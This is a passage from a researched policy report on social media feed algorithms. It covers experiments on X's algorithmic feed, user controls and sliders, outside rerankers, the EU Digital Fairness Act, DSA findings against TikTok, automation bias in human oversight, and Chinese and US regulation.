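| Followed conservative accounts on X | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, which Republicans consider important (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). The other differences between the first two groups in the table are also statistically significant. Opinion moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. The index is better evidence than any single answer, since researchers who test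 many answers will find some differences by chance.

Turning the algorithm off had almost no effect on the same index, which moved by 0.02 standard deviations, and not back towards the left. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because this half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other. The published figures imply that any shift back was probably smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, about a quarter of the shift that turning the algorithm on produced.

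Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shifts in opinion occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

#### What the algorithm left behind

To find out why the effects were so lopsided, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts each would see under each setting. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed. Political activists supplied 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological feed, while news organisations supplied 11.3% and 26.7% respectively.

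People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues compared what participants would have seen on the chronological tab at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts made up about 24% of the posts for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, compared with about 15% for those who had not.

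A long-time user who turns off the algorithm is therefore still partly influenced by it. She stops seeing posts from accounts she doesn't follow, but still sees posts from accounts she found through the algorithm and followed, and these may well be the ones she finds most persuasive. In the experiment, turning the algorithm off did not significantly change which kinds of accounts people followed.

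This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from the rest in ways that the survey did not measure, such as wanting more control. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, and the difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off remained. However, no participant turned the algorithm on and later off again, so the claim that its effect persists rests on comparing different groups of people. Opinions held for years might also need more than seven weeks to fade.

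The political direction of the result is specific to X in the summer of 2023, and X may have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone. Another platform's algorithm could push opinions to the left or in no consistent direction.

### Meta's 2020 experiment

In the best-known earlier test, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary of the results, these users spent less time and effort on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

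Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect politics. But the experiment tested only what happens when people turn an algorithm off, and X's users did not change their opinions then either. Nearly everyone in Meta's study had already spent years with the algorithm, so the study could not show what those years had done to them. (Critics also dispute how far temporary changes that Meta made to its ranking during the election affected the results.)

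Other experiments suggest that what people still see after they switch matters. People who stopped using Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 suggested that quitting reduced votes for Trump, though the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Unlike people who leave a platform, those who only turn off its algorithm still see posts from the accounts they follow.

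These results make the timing of an off switch important. A platform that asked users to choose a feed at sign-up would reach them before the algorithm had influenced whom they followed. For existing users, a better switch would also list the accounts they found through recommendations and offer to unfollow them. Nobody has yet shown that such a list would reverse changes in users' opinions, and users may have good reasons to keep following those accounts.

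Letting users turn off the algorithm may be worthwhile even if it doesn't change their political opinions, because some people want to spend less time online or don't want a company to study their habits. On X, turning the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was just short of statistical significance.

### Buttons and sliders

Many people like a personalised feed but would change some of it. The most common tool for this is a button such as "Not interested". Its weakness is that the platform decides what the button does.

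Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran an early large test of YouTube's user controls. For the 2022 study, 22,722 volunteers installed an extension that added a button to reject videos. The extension randomly sent YouTube different kinds of feedback, or none, and the researchers counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29%. The "dislike" button prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

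YouTube replied that it did not intend these controls to block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable design choice, but the button's wording doesn't convey it. A person who rejects a diet video may mean that video, that channel, or diet videos in general. TikTok's button seems to work better, because Kaplan and colleagues found it the most effective of that platform's controls. The YouTube figures are four years old, and its recommender system has changed since.

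#### A news feed with sliders

Sliders let people say more exactly what they want. For *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024), Liu, Shivaram and colleagues had 102 Americans use an experimental political news service for about an hour each in late 2021. All could vote articles up or down. Half could also open a page showing what the system had inferred about them on eleven topics, such as guns and taxes. One set of sliders there changed how much of each topic they got, and another made the articles on that topic lean further left or right.

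The service calculated each article's score as

score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an upvote + 0.6 × match with the sliders

The match was the average of two similarities, one for topics and one for political stance. Suppose one article has a 90% chance of an upvote and a match of 0.2, and a second has a 50% chance and a match of 0.8. The first scores 0.48 and the second 0.68, so the second ranks higher because it better fits the user's stated wishes, even though she is more likely to upvote the first. Few commercial feeds give stated wishes this much weight.

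Liu and colleagues scored how extreme the recommended articles were, from 0 for the political centre to 2 for either far end. Among users who started with the most extreme articles, scores fell by 0.40 points for slider users and barely changed for similar users without sliders. Among those who started with the least extreme articles, scores rose by 0.15 points for slider users and fell by 0.12 points for similar users without sliders. Some people evidently found their feeds too partisan, while others found them too bland.

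Both groups also ended up with a narrower range of views. This can happen even as a feed becomes more moderate. For example, a feed with half its articles from the far left and half from the far right has the maximum extremeness score of 2 and a diversity score of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reader moves every slider to the centre, both scores fall to zero. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one is more concerned about extreme content or a narrow range of views.

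The study is small, and its results on extremeness are suggestive at best. None of the differences between users with and without sliders meets the researchers' stricter threshold, which corrects for testing several outcomes at once. The service took people to the slider page after every five articles. On a real platform, they would have to find the page themselves and would probably use it less. People with sliders said they learned more about how recommendations work, but they enjoyed the articles less.

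The users who moved to the extremes told the system what they wanted and got it, without anybody exploiting their impulses, so their shift is not obviously a failure to prevent manipulation. A government that gives people control to make them more moderate may be disappointed, because control helps users pursue their own aims, whatever those are.

### Rankings made by outsiders

The platform still decides which sliders users get. Some researchers and campaigners would let users choose an outside provider, such as a newspaper, a university or a software company, to rank the posts the platform supplies.

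Piccardi and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2025 that an outsider can rerank the feed on X without the company's help. They built a browser extension that intercepted the algorithmic feed before it appeared on the screen. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down. The researchers tested it on 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign.

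When Piccardi and colleagues moved the hostile posts down, people felt warmer towards the other party, and when they moved them up, people felt colder, by about two points in either case on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was small, but Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation when people swapped the entire feed for seven weeks. A chronological feed orders posts by time and isn't designed to reduce hostility, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of hostile posts specifically. An algorithm designed to reduce hostility may therefore do so more effectively than a chronological feed.

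In the experiment, the same extension could increase or reduce people's hostility, depending on a setting that the researchers controlled. An outside provider would have this power over everyone who used its ranking. Users could leave a provider they distrusted, which is an advantage over having one ranking per platform, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong. AI agents that choose on a user's behalf raise the same problem.

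#### Access, cost and privacy

A browser extension can reorder only the posts that a platform sends. In the August 2026 code, X's software narrows a few thousand candidates to 35 posts, so an extension meant to show calmer political posts may find none among the 35. Extensions also generally can't change feeds in phone apps, where many people read them, and a platform could block an extension, as Facebook did with Ad Observer. To choose from more posts and work in the app, an outside service would need the longer list of candidates and permission to put its ranking back into the app. The DSA doesn't require platforms to provide this to commercial or civic services, since Article 40 gives data to researchers for studies, not to services for everyday use.

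Since 2023, Bluesky, a smaller network, has let anyone publish a feed that other users can add to their app. The feed creator's server sends Bluesky a list of posts, and Bluesky displays them. This is much easier on a network where nearly all posts are public than on Facebook, where many are visible only to friends.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. If a user scrolls past 300 posts a day and a language model processes 300 tokens (fragments of words) to judge each one, the total is about 33 million tokens a year. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million, the provider would pay about $3.30 per user. It could reduce this cost by judging a popular post once and reusing the result for everyone. But few people pay for a feed they can get free, and a provider funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platform to keep users scrolling.

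Privacy is harder to solve. A provider that ranks someone's Facebook feed has to read it, including posts by friends who never agreed to this. Facebook raised the same objection against Ad Observer, and the objection would be stronger against a service with millions of users. A model that runs on the user's device could rank posts without sending them anywhere. It would probably be weaker than a large model on a server, but sorting hostile posts from friendly ones doesn't require the most capable systems.

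### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would extend users' control beyond the ranking to other parts of an app. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and cover all traders who deal with consumers, not only large platforms. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, services would have to let people disable features designed to encourage compulsive use and features whose makers could reasonably foresee that effect. Article 17's examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI.

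*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Digital Fairness Act also treats a decision to continue using a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could therefore apply to a free feed that takes up people's time.

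Critics object that the switch leaves the work to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) compares the plan to cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that people blamed the privacy rules for the annoyance. Domínguez de Olazábal is an adviser to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. The Commission had considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it feared disrupting business models and consumers' experience. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had asked for that default.

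Several members of the European Parliament agree with the critics. The Belgian Social Democrat Kathleen Van Brempt told The Brussels Times (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026) that the Commission was putting all the responsibility on users, even though the design of these apps undermines their choices. Her group also wants non-personalised recommendations to be the default. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that many consumers want these features and that adults should have "choice and transparency".

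Any default leaves some people with a setting they don't want. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users would rather not have endless scrolling and 40 enjoy it, but only one in four people changes a setting they dislike. If endless scrolling is on by default, 15 of the 60 turn it off and 45 keep a feature they don't want. If it is off by default, 10 of the 40 turn it on and 30 go without a feature they would enjoy. Having it off by default disappoints fewer people here, but would disappoint more if 60 users enjoyed endless scrolling and 40 didn't.

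Virkkunen's argument therefore depends on how many people want these features, and the evidence on that is weak. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are not typical users, so it can't show how many users want the features.

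The better argument for turning the features off by default concerns companies' incentives. A company profits from a feature that starts on when people fail to find the switch, as Meta did with its feed settings. If the feature starts off, the company will make the switch easy to find, and more than one in four of those who enjoy endless scrolling would then turn it on. The company might also pester everyone else to do so, but the proposal would ban nagging pop-ups.

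The opposite objection is that the law should not regulate these features at all. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition covering "compulsive" or "excessive" use might apply equally to books and television. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", and it counts against an outright ban. It is a weaker argument against an off switch, since people may reasonably want to stop autoplay whether or not they have a disorder. Feeds also differ from books because a platform can test variations on its users to find out which keeps them watching longest.

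Article 10 of the proposal separately prohibits interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature could break that rule even if users can turn it off. If it could not, a company could defend a manipulative design by pointing to a setting that few people open. The proposal should specify whether an off switch is a defence, and Parliament and the member states can still amend it. The rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

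The Commission is meanwhile using its existing powers. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that the design of Facebook and Instagram encourages addictive use and breaches the DSA, as Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports. If it confirms that finding, Meta may have to change the design itself, including for people who never change their settings.

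## Human control inside companies and by regulators

If Meta has to redesign its feeds, people at the company will have to decide what to change, and officials in Brussels will have to decide whether the change is enough. People can't control a feed by approving every recommendation, because there are far too many. X's software evaluates about 1,700 candidates each time it builds a feed, by Bekavac and Mayer's count, so it makes about 17,000 decisions a day for someone who opens the app ten times. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need almost 24 hours to check one user's day.

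Limiting human review to what users see would not make it much easier. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users, each shown about 400 videos a day. At five seconds per video, checking them all would take about 28 million reviewers working eight hours a day.

People can therefore control these systems only through decisions that affect many recommendations at once. They choose the objective (what the ranking score rewards) and decide which new versions to launch. They can also set limits that apply regardless of the score, such as a cap on how many diet videos one person gets.

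### Choosing what the feed rewards

The weights in X's formula reward what users do. A company could instead reward what users say they want to see, known as their stated preference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the top ten posts in their algorithmic feeds and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

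The posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06), but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had nonetheless found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer.

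Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed of the ten posts that each user most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed, so users apparently don't mind hostility towards their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell considerably and the feed did not become more one-sided.

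Nobody used this third feed in practice, and the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of the posts available for it. A platform could choose from thousands of posts, perhaps including civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

Platforms can't ask users about every post, but they can survey some users and train a model to predict the answers. They then add the predicted answer to the ranking formula as another reaction with its own weight. In the earlier example where a reply counted as much as 27 likes, the election post scored 0.37 and the garden photograph 0.254. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that the user would say she wanted to see the election post and a 60% chance for the photograph. The photograph then ranks first if a "yes" counts for more than about 0.39 likes.

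The weight given to replies may deserve particular attention. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express other values (−0.15), especially for Democrats (−0.23). For Republicans the correlation was close to zero, and slightly positive when the researchers repeated the study.

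People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but Democrats' replies did not, perhaps because they were replying to posts they disagreed with. If so, a formula that strongly rewards replies would show them more posts they object to. This explanation is plausible, but only about 65 of the reactions analysed were replies, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. If it is right, X should have reduced the problem when it cut the value of a reply from 27 likes to 10.

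Companies might resist a new objective for fear of losing their audience. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets. On average across the five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

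The commercial cost and the benefit were both small. Users also reported slightly fewer good experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because authors would then have a reason to write differently, which is reasonable but untested. The extension also worked only on desktop computers.

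#### Penalising changes that the system causes

A feed can produce the preferences that its users state. Someone who has watched dieting videos for a year may sincerely say that she wants more of them. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to produce such preferences, because users with strong, predictable tastes are easier to keep engaged.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose an objective that removes much of this incentive. The system learns to maximise the average of

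r(u) + ν₁ × r(u₀) + ν₂ × r(u*)

Here r is the value of the chosen item according to a given set of preferences. The vector u represents the user's preferences now, after using the system, and u₀ represents her preferences before she used it. The preferences she would have developed if the feed had shown her items at random are u*, which Carroll and colleagues call her natural preferences. The coefficients ν₁ and ν₂ weight the last two terms, and both are zero in ordinary engagement ranking.

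Suppose a user starts out fond of gardening and not very interested in politics. A recommender can either keep showing her gardening or spend some weeks turning her into a political enthusiast. With ν₁ and ν₂ both set to 1, the invented values in the table give these totals:

| Value of the recommended post according to | Steered towards politics | Kept on gardening |
|---|---|---|
| The preferences she ends up with | 0.9 | 0.8 |
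| The preferences she started with | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Her natural preferences | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Engagement alone favours politics, 0.9 to 0.8, while the penalised objective favours gardening.

A company can't observe users' preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues train a model on records of what a recommender offered people and what they chose, then use it to simulate how their preferences would develop under a different recommender. A company could use this method to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone used it.

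They tested the idea on simulated users. For a system that planned ahead, the penalty raised the value of recommendations from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured by users' starting preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by their natural preferences. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which the researchers call a slight loss but few companies would accept willingly. The loss is only about 8% compared with an ordinary system that doesn't plan ahead, which scored 5.71. Because the researchers designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase engagement, the experiment doesn't show how much real recommenders change people's preferences.

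The main difficulty with the formula is that someone has to decide which changes in preference are legitimate. Judging a feed only against users' starting preferences would penalise it for introducing someone to a hobby she comes to love. Random recommendations aren't a neutral standard either, because they reflect whatever people upload most. If many uploads are about extreme diets, a drift towards them counts as natural. A feed that gradually interested a gambling addict in something else could score badly by both standards.

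Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the penalty will sometimes count against harmless systems. The company would also choose ν₁ and ν₂. If it set both close to zero, the penalty would hardly change the feed, but the company could still truthfully say that it penalised manipulation.

### Approving new versions

A company changes its feed far more often than it reconsiders the feed's objective. Typically, engineers build a new version, run an A/B test, and ask a manager or committee to approve it for all users. This gives people a chance to stop a harmful change, but only if the test measures the harm and runs long enough to detect it.

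Luo and colleagues studied a seemingly harmless ranking change on a Chinese video platform, which had recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to bed. For a week in spring 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

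The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% in the group eligible for reminders, and total use rose by 2.18%, although only 18% of the group received one. Eight weeks after the campaign, night-time use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, and that it learned about this interest and adjusted their feeds when they watched the reminders. During the campaign week, the share of celebrity entertainment in their feeds grew by 1.5% and that of games by 3.9%, while that of current affairs shrank by 1.8%. Randomisation makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain, partly because games gained more than celebrity entertainment did. People also became more likely to watch what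 the app recommended in almost every category, which could reflect better recommendations or a change in their habits.

A manager who judged the campaign by how many people watched the reminders would have called it a success. The company had to measure total use and keep a comparison group for weeks afterwards to notice the problem. The lesson applies to safety features in general, because anything that changes what users watch also changes the data the recommender learns from.

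Long comparisons can put users at risk when the new feature is a safeguard, because the comparison group goes without it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review. TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him, but a company can decide before such a test which users to exclude and what evidence would end it early.

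### Setting limits

A limit can be easier to enforce than an objective because it doesn't require anyone to weigh one good against another. TikTok has such a limit, which it calls dispersion. Its software tries to avoid showing users a series of similar videos on subjects that its rules allow but that may be harmful when repeated.

The amount of protection depends on the limit the company sets and on how reliably the software recognises the subject. If a person gets 400 videos a day and at most one in ten may be about dieting, she can still get 40 diet videos. If the software misses half of all diet videos, she could get 80.

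In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found that TikTok's 2025 risk report does not specify how much repetition the company tolerates. To support its estimate of the remaining risk, TikTok also cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures can't measure how well dispersion, which limits repetition, works, because it applies to videos that don't break the rules.

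### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

People can use these powers well only if they notice when a system is going wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally bad at this, since they either defer to the algorithm or override it when they shouldn't. Such policies can even make matters worse, because officials can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who supervises it.

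Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82% to 46%. These results show that expertise protects only partly against automation bias. They don't predict how often doctors go wrong in practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made errors unusually common.

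*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a less alarming result. Cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect advice from an AI system 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The study did not test whether people notice a problem that the system's advice leaves out, which someone approving a new feed would often need to do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, explanations of an AI system's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

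None of these people were approving changes to a recommender system. But a manager who sees that engagement has risen and no other measure has moved is also, in effect, looking at a machine's advice, and rejecting it takes work. There is some evidence that it helps to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance, though participants preferred designs that did not require it. A launch committee could similarly write down, before it sees any results, which harms the test must measure and what result would stop the launch.

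Green would put the burden on institutions instead of individual overseers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The DSA places a similar burden on very large platforms, though it doesn't require them to get approval in advance.

### Risk duties and the TikTok findings

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the design of their recommender systems. Platforms' measures against these risks must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. The articles let the European Commission object to the results of a ranking formula even if every recommended video is legal, though they don't prescribe a formula.

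The Commission can request information, open an investigation and issue preliminary findings, which the company may contest. As Peers explains, the company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments before the final decision. Otherwise the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices.

The European Commission sent TikTok three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The February findings concerned addictive design, including autoplay, endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations. The July findings concerned the protection of minors. The third set, announced on 6 November in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerned "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

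Officials told Martin that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. They believe that watching hundreds of these videos in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health, even though a single one may be harmless.

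The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that "Not interested" stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues had found that button the most effective of TikTok's controls, which could still be true if its effect fades over time.

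One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which supports the case for outside tests backed by official powers. The Commission is keeping its exact methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence, but outside researchers can't yet judge how strong it is.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company had acknowledged in its own risk report that repeated exposure could harm people's well-being, so the dispute is largely about how well it assessed that risk and whether its safeguards work. Isola points out that TikTok gave a single set of risk ratings to a broad category that includes rabbit holes, extended use and social comparison. Readers therefore can't tell how serious it considered rabbit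 holes alone.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. Research by Milli and colleagues gives this some support, since it found that the posts users said they wanted were less angry than those the algorithm chose. The support is weaker in this case because a person with an eating disorder may explicitly ask for diet videos. TikTok would probably still need to limit repetition, whatever signals it used.

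The same idea appears in the proposed KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Martin reports that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Because of the word "solely", a platform could comply by adding a stated-preference term with a tiny weight, and the election post in the example above would still rank first.

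### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

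The Act's explanatory text covers manipulative techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, which matches the view of the philosophers who think manipulation need not be hidden. Telling users about a manipulative technique is therefore not automatically a defence.

The ban would still be hard to apply to an ordinary feed. Article 5 covers systems that have a distorting effect, whether or not they were designed to, and the explanatory text says the company need not intend the harm. But an authority would have to show that the system used a manipulative technique and link that technique to a particular kind of decision and a significant harm. Lawyers can also argue about whether "purposefully" describes a ranking model that discovered the technique by itself. The explanatory text also says that common, lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves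 harmful manipulation.

Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A gambling problem, as in the earlier betting advertisement example, isn't on the list, so an authority would have to argue that it counted as a disability or that the system had exploited something else, such as debt.

Article 14 of the Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which generally excludes recommender systems. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to that class, but the final law left them out. The class does include some related systems, such as those for placing targeted job advertisements and those intended to influence how people vote. A general-purpose feed that happens to affect votes is unlikely to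 fall under the voting category, because that category depends on a system's intended purpose.

Where Article 14 does apply, the provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The experiment with the radiologists suggests that awareness alone may not be enough.

### China's register and off switch

Since March 2022, China's rules on algorithmic recommendations have required companies to offer users either an option that doesn't use their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the labels that a system uses to describe them. Article 38 of the DSA requires a similar option, but only on very large platforms, and doesn't include a right to delete labels.

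Companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Within ten working days of launching a service, they must file details including the type of algorithm and their own assessment of it. The regulator receives the fuller filing, while the public can look up a short description. From this, citizens can learn roughly what sort of system a company uses, but not the ranking weights that would let them predict which post comes first.

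Besides requiring disclosure, the rules forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to provide for human intervention in what their services display. The sleep-reminder campaign took place about two months after the rules took effect, and its outcome shows how hard it would be for even a willing company to comply with the ban on addictive algorithms.

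Companies must also promote "mainstream" values and feature them prominently in places such as home pages and lists of popular searches. A regulator can use the same powers to stop a company from exploiting its users and to steer what those users read about politics. Official control protects people from manipulation only if something restrains the officials, such as independent courts or a free press. The DSA's critics in the US House of Representatives accuse the European Commission of similar political steering, though companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, as X has done.

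### Free speech law in the United States

American officials have less power to order changes to a feed, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms removed and ranked posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards for content, much as a newspaper editor does.

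The Court expressly left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, a question that matters a great deal for engagement ranking. A company that says its algorithm just gives people what they react to may weaken its claim that the feed expresses the company's own views. Most real feeds combine responses to behaviour with the company's judgements about content. X's software, for example, predicts users' reactions but also filters out spam and violence.

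Laws that compel disclosure may also fail in court. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments can require businesses to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. A notice that a feed uses a person's viewing history would probably meet this standard. Courts have been less willing to uphold requirements to report on harmful content.

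In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that the law forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A month earlier, the same court had blocked California's requirement that online businesses assess and reduce the risk of exposing children to harmful material. That requirement closely resembles Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, the law behind the TikTok findings, so US courts might block an American version of it.

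Rules about how a feed works have fared better in court than rules about what it contains. A California law prohibits platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", which select posts using information about the user, unless a parent consents. In September 2025 the same appeals court refused to block that part of the law, though it did block a provision about hiding the number of likes on posts. It said that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on the facts about each platform, so the trade association NetChoice could not settle the question on behalf of all its members. The ruling did not establish that the feed rule is constitutional, and it left individual companies free to bring their own challenges.

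The claim that a feed is speech can also hurt the companies that make it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court considered a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had attempted a "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. The court held that platforms' protection from liability for users' posts did not cover TikTok's recommendations, because under *Moody* they were the company's own expression. Other courts have interpreted this protection more broadly.

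States can avoid some of these constitutional questions by settling, because a company may agree to changes that a state might have no power to impose. TikTok recently settled with Alabama, but European officials told Martin that the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as their own case.

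## Chatbots that recommend and persuade

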